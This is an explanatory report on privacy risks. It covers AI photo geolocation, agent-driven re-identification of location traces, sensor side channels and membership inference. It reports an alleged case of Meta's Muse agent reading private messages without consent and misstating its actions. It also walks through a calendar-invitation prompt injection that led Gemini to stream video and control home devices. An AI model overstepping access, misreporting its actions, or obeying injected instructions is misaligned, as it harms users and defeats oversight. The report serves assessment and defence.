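In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) split the inference into two stages to study it. The model first lists everything in the picture that might indicate a place, without guessing the location. It then narrows the location from country to state, city, neighbourhood and street, checking its guesses with web searches. One test photograph showed a shopping street with flats above the shops. The model read three shop signs, found that all three businesses had branches in one district of Austin, Texas, and named the street corner and the apartment building from which it inferred the picture had been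 taken.

Different clues support different levels of precision. For photographs that the model placed within a kilometre, its own account of its reasoning included signs in 69% of cases, small pieces of street infrastructure in 66% and building styles in 56%. For coarser guesses, its account included the type of landscape (80%), plants (75%) and climate (75%). A photograph of a bare hillside can therefore reveal a region, but identifying an address usually requires something that people built or wrote.

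### Scoring a guess

Testers measure the distance along the Earth's surface between the guessed and true coordinates, then count how many guesses fall within set limits. Shi and colleagues treat 1 km as street level, 25 km as city level and 200 km as regional. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, use 564 metres, because California's privacy law treats location data as sensitive if it places someone within that radius. Some tests instead check whether the model named the right city or country. Those scores need to be compared with a baseline, such as the score from always naming the most common country.

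In Shi and colleagues' test, the best model's median error was 9 km, but its mean error was 521 km because a few guesses were on the wrong continent. The median is therefore a better guide than the mean to the error for a typical picture.

Several studies also report points from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess locations from Google Street View. With *d* for the error in kilometres, researchers approximate the game's rule as:

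score = 5,000 × e^(−*d*/1,492)

A guess 1 km from the target earns 4,997 points, and a guess 25 km away earns 4,917. For someone in hiding, that 80-point gap could be the difference between a stranger knowing her neighbourhood and knowing only her city. An assessor should ask for the share of guesses within a kilometre of the target instead of this score, which suits a game played on a world map.

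### What models achieve

*Nowhere to Hide?* (2026), by the campaign group Privacy International, presents research from a project with three universities, funded by the UK's AI Security Institute. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments. The researchers gave 25 models photographs from four collections and asked each for a country, city, neighbourhood, exact place and coordinates. GPT-4.1 was the most precise, but its success depended heavily on the kind of picture. The table compares its results with those of the two studies already mentioned.

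| Photographs | Model | Share placed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures like those on social media (Grainge and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | 61% within 1 km |
| Outdoor pictures from the photo site Flickr (Grainge and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | 19% within 1 km |
| Street views from around the world (Grainge and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | 12% within 100 km |
| Selfies, homes and streets in California (Luo and colleagues) | GPT-5, allowed three guesses | 22% within 564 m |
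| Ordinary outdoor pictures without landmarks (Shi and colleagues) | Gemini 3 Flash | 26% within 1 km, 58% within 25 km |

The 61% figure is the most likely to appear in a headline, and it needs careful interpretation. About 85% of the pictures in that collection contain text, such as a shop name. Every model's result on the collection is a whole percentage, which suggests that the researchers used only about 100 of its 1,000 pictures. The figure is a fair warning to people whose photographs include a readable sign, but it is too high for most other pictures.

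Luo and colleagues came closer to the case that worries people most by taking 500 photographs on iPhones, staging selfies and scenes around private homes. The reasoning models they tested, excluding Anthropic's, which often declined to answer, were about twice as likely as 268 non-experts to guess within 564 metres of the right place. Pictures of homes were harder to place than portraits taken in public. Pictures in which the clue was a reflection in a car or window were the hardest, with a success rate of about 4% on one guess.

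Shi and colleagues' result is the best estimate for an ordinary outdoor photograph. Both models they tested are low-cost versions, so stronger ones would probably do better. The two-stage procedure roughly doubled the share of pictures that GPT-5-mini placed within a kilometre, from 8% with a simple request to 17%. If one photograph in four can be located this precisely, someone who has posted twenty has probably posted at least one that can, although an attacker still has to tell the right guesses from the wrong ones.

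*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested 23 models on Street View scenes in which a model can turn, zoom and walk along the road. On 42 rounds from the GeoGuessr world championship, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 4,352 points, equivalent to an error of about 207 km. The better of the two human finalists in each round averaged 4,770, equivalent to 70 km. The humans had only a minute per round, but they could place their guess on a map, and counting only the better of two players raises their average. The strongest models moved about three times per round or less, so being able to walk around mattered less than one might expect. Claude Opus 4.8 kept 98% of its score when the researchers cut off half of every view, which suggests that a tightly cropped photograph could still contain plenty of clues to its location.

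Privacy International lists stalking and other gendered threats, covert surveillance, discriminatory policing and commercial profiling among the risks, and warns that people may become afraid to speak or assemble. The measurements support some of these fears better than others. A stalker needs only one good guess and can check it in person. A police force scanning thousands of protest photographs would have to deal with many wrong guesses, and an advertiser would find Shi and colleagues' cost of 17 cents per picture expensive. But a platform that hosts the photographs could build a cheaper system, and often already knows where some of its users are.

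### How photograph tests go wrong

Photographs of landmarks are the easiest fault to spot in a test collection, and older collections contain many of them. Recognising the Eiffel Tower doesn't show that a model can locate a picture of someone's back garden. Shi and colleagues filtered out landmarks with software and then by eye.

A model may also have seen the test pictures, with their locations, during training. *LocationAgent* (2026) warns that this can inflate results on public collections. Even in Shi and colleagues' test, 479 of the 525 photographs came from existing datasets. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 placed 38% of pictures within 25 km on a long-used collection, but only 18% on a newer one. The model may have memorised pictures from the older collection, or the newer pictures may be harder to place. *Pinpoint* (2026)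 describes a specialised system with the best results on the standard collections, but also cautions that such results may not show how well a system handles unseen images.

Mao and colleagues checked for memorisation by adding 80 Street View locations that had never appeared in a broadcast match. Nineteen of the 23 models scored higher on these than on the championship rounds, so familiarity with the broadcasts probably did not help them.

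Using new photographs does not solve every testing problem. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) tested models on new pictures taken in Seoul, and most did better than on the older ones. The paper attributes this partly to clearer text and partly to the models' tendency to guess Seoul for anything Korean. New pictures from several smaller towns would have exposed that tendency.

When people test a chatbot on their own pictures, it may also draw on information about where they are. In *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reports giving OpenAI's o3 a photograph from a bar near his home in El Granada, California. It first guessed a town about 200 miles away, then offered El Granada as its second choice. He had switched off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, but later discovered that it also had access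 to his approximate location. Google's Gemini openly cited his current location. Willison then tried pictures from Madagascar and Buenos Aires, using screenshots to remove the EXIF data, and still got convincing answers. His experience suggests testing with new pictures taken far from the tester, with the metadata removed and the model given no memory or access to the tester's location.

Scores can also understate what a model can do. In Mao and colleagues' championship rounds, 46% of attempts scored zero, mostly because the model declined to answer or ran out of steps. GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points on the 80 new locations, but 4,324 on those where it gave an answer. Similarly, *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* reports that Gemini 3 Flash placed 29% of pictures within 2,000 km, while Shi and colleagues found that the same model placed 95% within 2,500 km. Harder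 pictures alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. An assessor who finds a surprisingly low score should check how often the model answered, because an attacker can rephrase the question or switch to another model.

### Four points in place and time

A movement record, or trace, is a list of times and coordinates for one device. Suppose a woman's colleague knows that the woman was at the office on Monday morning, in a certain supermarket on Tuesday evening, outside a school on Thursday afternoon and at a party on Saturday night. Hundreds of traces may include the first point, but very few will include all four.

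In 2013 de Montjoye and colleagues measured this effect in the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of them. The proportion varies with the data. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found nearly 75% for four points in records from Shenzhen, with a ceiling near 80% however many points the attacker had. Adding more people to a dataset offers little protection. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) could still single out up to 93% of people when locations were areas of about a square kilometre and times were rounded to the hour.

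A unique trace does not by itself identify a person. The 95% figure means that only one record in the dataset contains those four points. To link that record to a particular person, an attacker must learn four points about them from another source, and those points must match the record. Sources often disagree about where and when someone was. For example, a card payment might carry the time the bank processed it instead of the time it was made. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018), a survey of the field, describes research which found that such mismatches were large and that earlier work had underestimated their effect.

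An attacker who has no particular target can start from the trace instead. The place where a phone stays overnight is usually its owner's home, and an address can lead to a name. In 2007 John Krumm tried this with two weeks of GPS data from 172 drivers and an online phone directory, and named about 5% of the drivers. His software often picked the wrong house, and the directory had no entry for 43% of the addresses the drivers gave.

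### Agents that put a name to a trace

In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) repeated the attempt with AI agents. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and generated three weeks of artificial movements around each one's real home and workplace. The agents inferred the two locations from the times of day, converted them to addresses and checked a Swiss register for how many households shared the building. The agents then searched public directories, company websites and social media for a resident whose job matched the workplace. If the evidence was too weak at any stage, the system stopped without naming anyone.

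The researchers also searched the web themselves to decide whether each volunteer was identifiable. The table compares their judgement with what the agents did.

| Researchers' own judgement | Agents named a person | Agents named only a household | Agents stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person could be named (25) | 18, all correctly | 2 | 5 |
| Only a household could be named (2) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Neither (16) | 1, wrongly | 1, wrongly | 14 |

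The agents gave 19 names, of which 18 were right. They therefore named 72% of the 25 identifiable volunteers, or 42% of all 43. Each attempt cost an average of $2.24 and took 17 minutes. Once an attacker has the name, the rest of the trace reveals that person's other movements, such as a Friday trip to a children's football club.

The 42% success rate is the better estimate for a whole dataset, because a buyer does not know in advance which owners are identifiable. But it comes from a small group of volunteers, three quarters of whom were named on a company website. People with no employer or no online presence would be harder to find. The rate may also be lower in countries without Switzerland's building register, or higher where property records name the owner.

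The study shows that agents can get from a home and a workplace to a name, a step that used to need a skilled person. Because the movements were artificial, it is weaker evidence that agents can find the right home in real data, where GPS errors may point to the house next door. The simulation also had everyone at home at night and at work by day, so it did not test the system on night workers. On the other hand, the simulated leisure stops were random noise, while real ones could help an attacker, who might match a weekly visit to a sports club with the club's published team list. Thees and colleagues call the study a test of feasibility, and its percentages would need testing on a broker's files before being applied to them.

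### How phone locations reach brokers

The case of Gravy Analytics, an American data broker, shows how an ordinary phone's location data can end up in such a file. Some apps contain code from outside companies that collects the phone's location. Others reveal it when they sell advertising space through an automated auction. The app sends the auction a request that often includes the phone's location and advertising identifier, and many companies can read the request even if they never buy the space. A broker can collect location data through both routes and from other brokers. The identifier links all of a phone's recorded locations, though it isn't a name.

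On 3 December 2024 the FTC took action against Gravy and its subsidiary Venntel for unlawfully selling data that tracked people to sensitive places, which can include clinics. The resulting order banned them from selling or using sensitive location data, except for national security and law enforcement.

In January 2025, about a month after the FTC acted, Gravy's parent company disclosed that an intruder had used a stolen key to get into its cloud storage. A sample of the data that appeared online contained tens of millions of location points. The files listed thousands of apps as sources, but the makers of some, including Tinder, said they had no relationship with Gravy. Gravy may have obtained their users' locations through the advertising auctions. After the breach, an assessor cannot assume that only paying customers will see a broker's data, and an order that limits future sales does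 not affect copies already stolen.

Phone companies are another source of location data, because a network has to track which mast a phone is using. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in favour of federal fines against AT&T and Verizon over the sale of access to customers' locations, according to Techdirt's *location data* coverage.

### Governments as buyers

In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police need a warrant to obtain long-term location records from a phone company. Agencies can buy similar data from a broker without a warrant, and the FBI told the Senate in March 2026 that it still does so, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It's Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026).

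The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) further limited the police but did not settle that question. Police investigating a robbery had obtained Google's data on every phone within 150 metres of a credit union. The Court held that obtaining the defendant's location data was a search under the Fourth Amendment. But the officers had demanded the data under a warrant, so agencies can still argue that buying data that a broker also sells to other customers is different.

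Outsiders know little about how much commercial data agencies buy. The US intelligence agencies published their first report on commercial data in September 2026, with some figures on purchases and spending. Sherman (2026) argues in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* that the report has widened the transparency gap between intelligence agencies and federal law enforcement, which discloses less.

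AI analysis lets an agency afford to examine more people. Suppose it buys the traces of 5,000 phones that were near a demonstration. At the average cost in Thees and colleagues' study, trying to name every owner would take $11,200, less than many agencies would spend on an analyst for two months. If the study's rates held, the agents would produce about 2,200 names. About 116 of those would be wrong, and people who were not near the demonstration might come under suspicion for attending it.

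A government that buys movement records may not need web searches to identify people, since it can match homes against its own records. A model would save it more work by reading thousands of named traces and picking out who met whom, who changed their routine or who stayed overnight where. Thees and colleagues did not test this kind of analysis, and its error rate could be much higher, because two phones in the same block of flats may belong to friends or to neighbours who have never spoken.

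## Checking whether sensors can be switched on, and what they would reveal

People who fear that a phone or an AI assistant is spying on them often imagine a microphone that turns on unprompted and software that understands what it records. This would require someone to gain access to a sensor and a model to infer private facts from its signal. An assessor should check these two conditions separately, because a sensor can easily meet only one of them.

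Software can transcribe most of what a microphone records, so phone makers restrict access to the microphone. The gyroscope, which measures how a phone turns, reveals much less, and Android lets an open app read it without asking for permission. An eavesdropper who uses Wi-Fi needs no access to the target's devices, but can only recognise people they have recorded before.

### Routes to a sensor

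Apps usually get access to sensors because users give them permission. Someone who lets a messaging app use the microphone for voice notes has usually also let it record at other times while the app is open. They may soon forget that they agreed, much as Priva-See's users had not realised what an app could infer from their calendars.

Voice assistants also switch on by accident. A smart speaker listens continuously for its wake word and starts sending sound to its maker when it detects that word. For *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues played 134 hours of television programmes near popular speakers. In some cases, there was about one false activation an hour. On some devices, one false activation in ten lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to record a sentence or two about a diagnosis.

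Malware is a well-documented way to switch on a phone's sensors. Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments, can turn on the camera and microphone, and investigators have found it on the phones of journalists and dissidents.

Courts can also compel a company to switch on a sensor. The FBI once obtained an order making a company open a car's built-in emergency line so that agents could listen to the people inside. A US appeals court ruled against the FBI in 2003 because the eavesdropping had disabled the emergency service. That reasoning does not rule out an order that leaves the service working.

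An assistant that can operate apps adds two more ways to switch on a sensor. It could plausibly start a call or recording by misinterpreting a user's request, though no well-documented case is public. An outsider could also hijack it with instructions hidden in a message, which researchers have demonstrated on a widely used product.

No AI system is publicly known to have covertly switched on a camera or microphone of its own accord. The closest report, TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission*, describes a writer's disputed claim that Meta's personal agent looked through texts without consent and gave a false account of what it was doing. An agent that tried to switch on a sensor by itself would still need access to it, so many of the defences against a hijacked assistant would also apply.

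### The calendar invitation

A language model receives its user's requests and the documents it reads as one stream of text, so it can follow an instruction in a document as if the user had given it. Deliberately exploiting this weakness is called indirect prompt injection. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used it against Google's Gemini assistants. They sent the target a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the target asked about upcoming events, the assistant read the title along with the rest of the calendar. It carried out the instructions after the target made another ordinary remark.

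In one demonstration, the assistant opened Zoom on an Android phone and streamed video of the target to the attacker's meeting. In others, it opened the windows of a flat, turned on the lights and started the boiler. It could also open a web page that used the phone's IP address to reveal its approximate location. The attacker needed the target's email address but no special equipment.

Nassi and colleagues ran the attacks only on their own accounts. Launching other apps worked only on Android. Some calendar settings block invitations from strangers, although a jealous husband or a manager would often count as a known sender. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which classes the video-call attack as spyware, adds that the attack may not trigger, because the assistant has to retrieve the invitation first. The demonstrations therefore show that the attack could work on a real product, but not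 how often it would succeed against strangers.

The attacker did not need to obtain camera permission, because Zoom already had it. An assistant that can open an app can use the permissions the phone has granted that app. An assessor who checks only the assistant's own permissions would miss this route.

The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google responded by requiring more confirmations before sensitive actions, handling web links more strictly and adding software to detect injected instructions. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of them working. According to Android Authority, Google says it has fixed these flaws, but experts warn that similar ones remain a serious risk.

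The researchers estimated that a full set of defences would reduce the risk of covert video streaming from critical to medium, because an attacker would then need expertise in AI, a cluster of processors and months of preparation. This rating is a judgement, not a measured success rate, and it depends on such expertise staying scarce. AI models that help people find security flaws make that scarcity less likely to last.

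### What personal agents could reach in late 2026

The Gemini assistants mostly responded only when asked a question, but newer personal agents work in the background and can act without being asked each time. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan and began offering them in Europe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

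*OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026) reports that a Dot starts with access only to its own virtual computer in the cloud and asks permission before using anything else. The user can then let it operate one Mac at a time, while the ChatGPT app is open on that Mac. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists custom rules and a separate check before a Dot acts.

Access to sensors depends mainly on whether the Mac is connected. The cloud computer has no camera or microphone in the user's home, whereas a Mac usually has both, along with calling apps that already have permission to use them. Whether a Dot could start a call depends on the Mac's settings and on OpenAI's checks. An assessor can test this by asking the Dot to start a call on a test account and noting whether anything blocks it.

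Meta's Muse has similar reach. *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar* (Gangwar, 2026) described a test version that would manage emails and track spending in users' bank accounts. After the launch, ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reported that Muse could also book appointments and call customer service. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Muse cannot read the passwords and card numbers in its secure store, and promised an option that would prevent even Meta from accessing a user's agent.

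That option would protect users from Meta but might not protect them from an intruder on their own device. Patrick Wardle, a specialist in Apple security, advised people not to install Muse because malware could invisibly take over the access it needs. ABC News does not report any victims of such an attack, but the concern is reasonable because an intruder who controls the agent gains access to every account and app the user has connected, without breaking into each one.

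### Speech from a gyroscope

Sound makes a phone vibrate very slightly, and its gyroscope can detect the movement. For *Gyrophone* (2014), Michalevsky, Boneh and Nakibly played recordings of spoken digits through loudspeakers near a phone and trained software to tell 11 words apart using only the gyroscope. The software identified 65% of the words when it was trained and tested on one speaker's voice, and 26% when it was tested on speakers it had not been trained on. Random guessing would identify 9%.

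Even the better result is far from a transcript, because an ordinary conversation contains thousands of different words. The phone's position also matters. In *Speechless* (2018), Anand and Saxena found that motion sensors responded to a loudspeaker on the same surface, but not noticeably to people talking in the room, so a phone lying beside a speakerphone is more exposed than one in a handbag.

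Android now limits most apps to 200 gyroscope readings a second unless they declare a need for more. The 2014 attack worked at about that rate, so the limit does not prevent it. Motion sensors reveal more about most people through steps and gait, as Apple's health study showed, than through speech.

### Recognising people by Wi-Fi

A person walking through a room reflects and absorbs radio waves, which changes the signal between a Wi-Fi router and the devices connected to it. Since Wi-Fi 5, many devices have regularly sent the router a compressed report on that signal so that it can aim its transmissions. These reports are unencrypted, so anyone nearby can record them with an ordinary Wi-Fi adapter, without the network's password.

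*BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025) tested whether the reports could identify people by the way they walk. The researchers recorded 197 participants, of whom 161 produced usable data. Each walked normally through the room 40 times. A model trained on about four fifths of the walks identified who had made the others 99.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% for random guessing. The same model recognised people reliably when they carried a backpack or a crate of bottles.

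The researchers also gave the model recordings of the empty room made before each participant came in. Even with two guesses, it named the person who came before or after only 2.3% of the time, so it was not simply recognising the conditions of each session. But participants took part for at most an hour, so the test does not show whether the model would recognise someone months later in different shoes. The researchers also did not allow baggy clothes, skirts, dresses or heels.

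Moving the equipment causes a larger problem for an attacker. When Todt and colleagues trained the model with a device in one position and tested it with a device in another, accuracy mostly fell below 5%. It exceeded 25% in one test, between two positions that differed only in height. An attacker would therefore need new recordings after someone moved the laptop, or would have to use equipment that stays in place, such as a café's payment terminal.

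The test also included no strangers. The model always chose one of the 161 people it was trained to recognise, so it would give one of their names to anyone who walked past. Suppose 2,000 people pass a café in a day, including all 161. At the measured accuracy, the model would name about 160 people correctly and the other 1,840 wrongly, a precision of 8%. The attacker could discard doubtful matches, but nobody has measured how well that would work here.

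Within those limits, the risk is serious for someone an attacker can record repeatedly in one place. The attacker might learn to recognise a regular visitor's walk while she carries her phone, using the phone's network identifier as a label. The attacker might then recognise her by her walk when she leaves the phone at home to attend a protest. This would not reveal her name, but the attacker might be able to find it from the identifier.

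Wi-Fi reports can also support other inferences. *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback* (2026) cites earlier attacks that inferred what someone was typing and detected through a wall whether a room was occupied, which would be more useful to a burglar than a person's name.

No ready defence exists. Todt and colleagues found that removing many of the reports barely reduced accuracy. Encrypting the reports would require a change to the Wi-Fi standard and might make older devices incompatible. A household can switch off this form of signal aiming if its router has the setting, though doing so would probably slow its Wi-Fi, and it cannot change the setting on a neighbour's router.

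### Passwords from the sound of typing

A microphone can reveal what people type as well as what they say, because keys in different places sound slightly different. Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad tested this in *A Practical Deep Learning-Based Acoustic Side Channel Attack on Keyboards* (2023). They pressed each of 36 letter and number keys on one MacBook Pro 25 times and trained a model on the recordings. It identified 95% of the test keystrokes recorded by a phone beside the laptop and 93% of those recorded through Zoom. Random guessing would have identified about 3%.

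A password is harder to recover than a single key. If errors are independent, the chance of getting all 12 characters of a password right is about 54% for the phone recording (0.95¹²) and 42% for Zoom. The attacker could improve on this by trying the model's second choices, but many websites block repeated attempts.

The training and test keystrokes came from the same laptop in the same experiment. Keystrokes would be harder to recognise on a stranger's keyboard, with fast typing or with background noise. Capital letters would also be harder, because the Shift key changes a character without necessarily making a separate sound at the same moment. But an attacker on a video call can see what the target types in the chat and use the words to label the sounds. If a password manager fills in the password, there is no typing sound to record.

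Most people expose more by speaking near a microphone than by typing. A model can transcribe a recording and draw all the inferences it could draw from written text, including about people who never used the device.

### Smart glasses and bystanders

Smart glasses record many people who haven't given permission. The wearer agrees to the camera and microphone during setup, but a woman at the next table sees, at most, a small light. She can refuse an app permission on her own phone, but she has no setting that controls someone else's glasses.

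In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, used Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to find strangers' names and personal details such as home addresses. They streamed video from the glasses to a computer, searched the web for matching faces, used an LLM to pull names from the results and looked up those names on data brokers' pages. They did not release their software or measure its accuracy on a representative group of strangers. The glasses supplied only the video, which a phone could also have captured, but people are more likely to notice a phone pointed at them.

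Agents could make such recording more routine. ABC News reports that in September 2026 Meta introduced Muse Charm, a keychain-sized device for using its Muse agent without a phone, and said that Muse would come to its glasses over the following months. To help its wearer remember names or conversations, an assistant may record many people who are not using it. The provider's retention rules and the limits on what the assistant may share then determine what happens to their words.

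Meta's glasses show a light while recording. The light does not warn bystanders who don't notice it or don't know what it means, and an owner can tamper with it. In 2025 the technology news site 404 Media reported that a hobbyist was disabling it for about $60. Staff at clinics, schools and changing rooms cannot rely on the light, so they should ask people to take the glasses off.

### Defences and how they fail

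The following table matches each route to a defence.

| Route | Defence | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Permission the user gave | A prompt that allows access once or only while the app is open | The user does not see what later recordings are for |
| Accidental activation | Wake-word detection on the device, so that it sends nothing beforehand | Similar-sounding speech triggers it |
| Assistant that misunderstands a request | Confirmation before any call or recording | Users approve requests out of habit |
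| Hidden instructions | Keeping assistants that read outside messages from launching apps | Useful assistants often need to do both |
| Malware | Prompt updates; a switch that cuts power to the sensor | Updates do not cover flaws the maker has not found; many phones have no switch |
| Legal compulsion | A sensor that the company cannot turn on remotely | A later software update may add that ability |

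Limits on background access block several ways of switching on sensors. Since 2018, Android has blocked apps from using the camera or microphone while they sit idle in the background. This prevents a game left in the background from recording overnight, but it does not stop an assistant from bringing a calling app to the front of the screen, as happened in the calendar attack.

An indicator can reveal an intrusion that a permission prompt did not prevent. Recent iPhones and Android phones show a coloured dot when an app uses the camera or microphone. Users can't see the dot while the phone is in a pocket, and malware that controls the operating system may be able to hide it. A light wired to the camera's power supply is harder to defeat, but wiring alone does not guarantee that a light will work. In *iSeeYou* (2014), Brocker and Checkoway reprogrammed the camera's chip on older MacBooks to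 keep the light off while the camera was on. Neither the dot nor the light shows when an app is reading the gyroscope or when someone outside is recording Wi-Fi reports.

Hardware switches give the strongest protection if they disconnect the right sensor. A sliding cover blocks a laptop's camera but leaves its microphone working. On recent MacBooks, closing the lid disconnects the microphone in hardware, but this doesn't protect a conversation held beside an open laptop. A smart speaker's mute button may cut the microphone's circuit or only send an instruction to the software.

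An assessor can test a mute button by pressing it during a recording and listening to the result. Silence after the press shows that the button works in normal use. To learn whether malware could override it, the assessor needs the maker's circuit diagram or an engineer who can open the device.

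## Testing whether a model reveals who was in its training data

A hospital can expose patients without releasing their records if it publishes something calculated from those records, such as a table of averages or a trained model. An attacker may use membership inference to learn that someone's record was in the data, which can be enough to reveal an illness, as with the addiction clinic's relapse model.

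### Finding one person in a genetic study

To find gene variants linked to a disease, researchers compare people who have the disease with people who don't. Many used to publish only how common each variant was in each group, assuming that these frequencies would not reveal who took part. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that someone who has a person's genetic profile can use the frequencies to check whether that person took part. If the person was in the patient group, this also reveals that they probably have the disease.

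At each position in the genome, their method compares the person's own genes with the frequency of a variant in the study group and in a reference population of similar ancestry:

shift = |person − reference population| − |person − study group|

The shift is positive if the person is closer to the study group. Suppose half of all copies of a gene carry a variant, and Maria carries it on both of hers. If she is one of 100 people in the study, the expected frequency in the group is 50.5% instead of 50%. Chance alone moves the frequency in a group that size by about 3.5 percentage points, so one position isn't enough to tell whether she is in the study. Averaging over 50,000 independent positions of this kind shrinks the chance variation to about 0.016 points, which makes a half-point shift easy to detect.

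When Homer and colleagues tested the method on pooled DNA, they identified every contributor to each pool of more than 40 people without wrongly flagging anyone else, even when a contributor supplied only about 0.2% of the DNA. In pools of two people, the method also flagged the contributors' close relatives, so a flagged person may be a contributor's parent or child. According to *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust responded by restricting access to such totals.

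### The membership game

Carlini and colleagues define a membership test for trained models as a game with a hidden coin:

1. A tester draws records at random from a population and trains a model on them.
2. The tester secretly flips a coin. On heads, the tester picks a record from the training data. On tails, the tester draws a new record from the same population.
3. The attacker receives the record and may put questions to the model.
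4. The attacker guesses heads or tails.

An attacker who guesses whether a record was in the training data without using the model will be right half the time. If an attacker does consistently better, the extra information must come from the model, as long as the records in the training data and those outside it come from the same population. Differential privacy limits how much better than chance any attacker can do.

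### Shadow models

A model's extra confidence about its training records tends to be greater if it has overfitted, which means that it has learned the quirks of those records as well as the general pattern. But an outsider does not know how confident a particular model should be about a record it has never encountered. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, solved this by building imitations of the target, called shadow models:

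1. The attacker collects or invents records that resemble the target's training data.
2. The attacker trains several shadow models on some of these records, in the same way as the target if possible.
3. The attacker enters both used and unused records into each shadow model and labels the answers "in" or "out".
4. A further model learns to tell the "in" answers from the "out" answers.
5. The attacker applies that model to the target's answer about the person of interest.

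The researchers trained models through commercial services, then attacked them without knowing how the services worked. Half of the records they tested were in the training data, so guessing would give a precision of 50%.

| Records | What the target model predicted | Precision of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | Which of 100 types of shopper | Median of 94% with Google's service and 74% with Amazon's |
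| Hospital stays in Texas | Which of 100 main procedures | Above 70% for half the procedures |
| Foursquare check-ins in Bangkok | Which of 30 types of visitor | 60% to 80% |

The check-in model was right about every record in its training data but only 66% of new ones, a clear sign of overfitting.

Later studies found that the attack was more complicated than necessary and less precise than it had seemed. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) nearly matched its accuracy just by flagging every record on which the model's error was below a fixed threshold. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) measured a precision of only about 67% on purchase data.

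### The likelihood ratio attack

A fixed threshold fails because some records are easier than others. A model may be very confident about a typical patient whether or not it trained on her record, but confident about an unusual patient only if it did. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues developed, therefore works out what to expect for each record separately:

1. The attacker trains many models on random samples of similar data, half of them with the target record and half without it.
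2. The attacker notes each model's confidence *p* in the correct answer for that record and converts it to a score, log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). These scores roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores from models that trained on the record and another to the scores from models that did not.
4. The attacker calculates the target model's score for the record and divides the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.

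Suppose the scores average 3 with the record and 1 without it, and both curves have a spread (standard deviation) of 1. The target model is 94% confident, which gives a score of 2.8:

ratio = e^(−(2.8 − 3)²/2) ÷ e^(−(2.8 − 1)²/2) = 0.98 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 5

A score of 2.8 is therefore about five times as likely if the model trained on the record as if it didn't. If the attacker initially put the probability of membership at 50%, it rises to 83%. If only one candidate in 100 is a member, it rises from 1% to about 5%.

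In a version that takes less computation, the attacker trains only models without the record and estimates what share of such models would score at least as high as the target model. In the example, about 3.6% would score 2.8 or more. The attacker doesn't need to train new models for each person they want to check.

Carlini and colleagues compared the attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Against a standard image classifier, LiRA found 8.4% of the members and the shadow-model attack found 0.3%. Against a small language model, LiRA found 1.4%. For most of these tests they trained 256 models. A hospital could do this to test a small model of its own, but few outsiders could do it for a large one. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) offers a warning sign that takes less computation, the ratio between a model's error on new records and its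 error on its training records. This ratio closely tracks LiRA's success but, like AUC, can hide a few badly exposed patients.

### LiRA against language models

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 language models to test how well LiRA works on them. The models had 10 million to 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns. The researchers trained reference models on over 20 billion tokens, or word fragments, of web text.

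The attack worked, but not well. For models trained in a typical way, with one pass over an amount of text suited to their size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were in it, compared with about 500 expected by chance. Many verdicts on individual texts could have changed if the model had been trained on the same texts in a different order.

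A billion parameters is small by current standards, and the results do not clearly show what to expect from larger models. Larger models were more exposed when the researchers kept the amount of text fixed, but the AUC did not rise steadily with size when the amount of text grew with the model.

### When members and non-members differ

Other studies have reported AUCs of about 0.8 against language models without training any reference models, but many of these results come from a basic error in the test. The developers of most models do not provide a random sample of text held back from training, so researchers assembled non-members afterwards, often from text published after the model's training data ended. An attack can then succeed by distinguishing old text from new.

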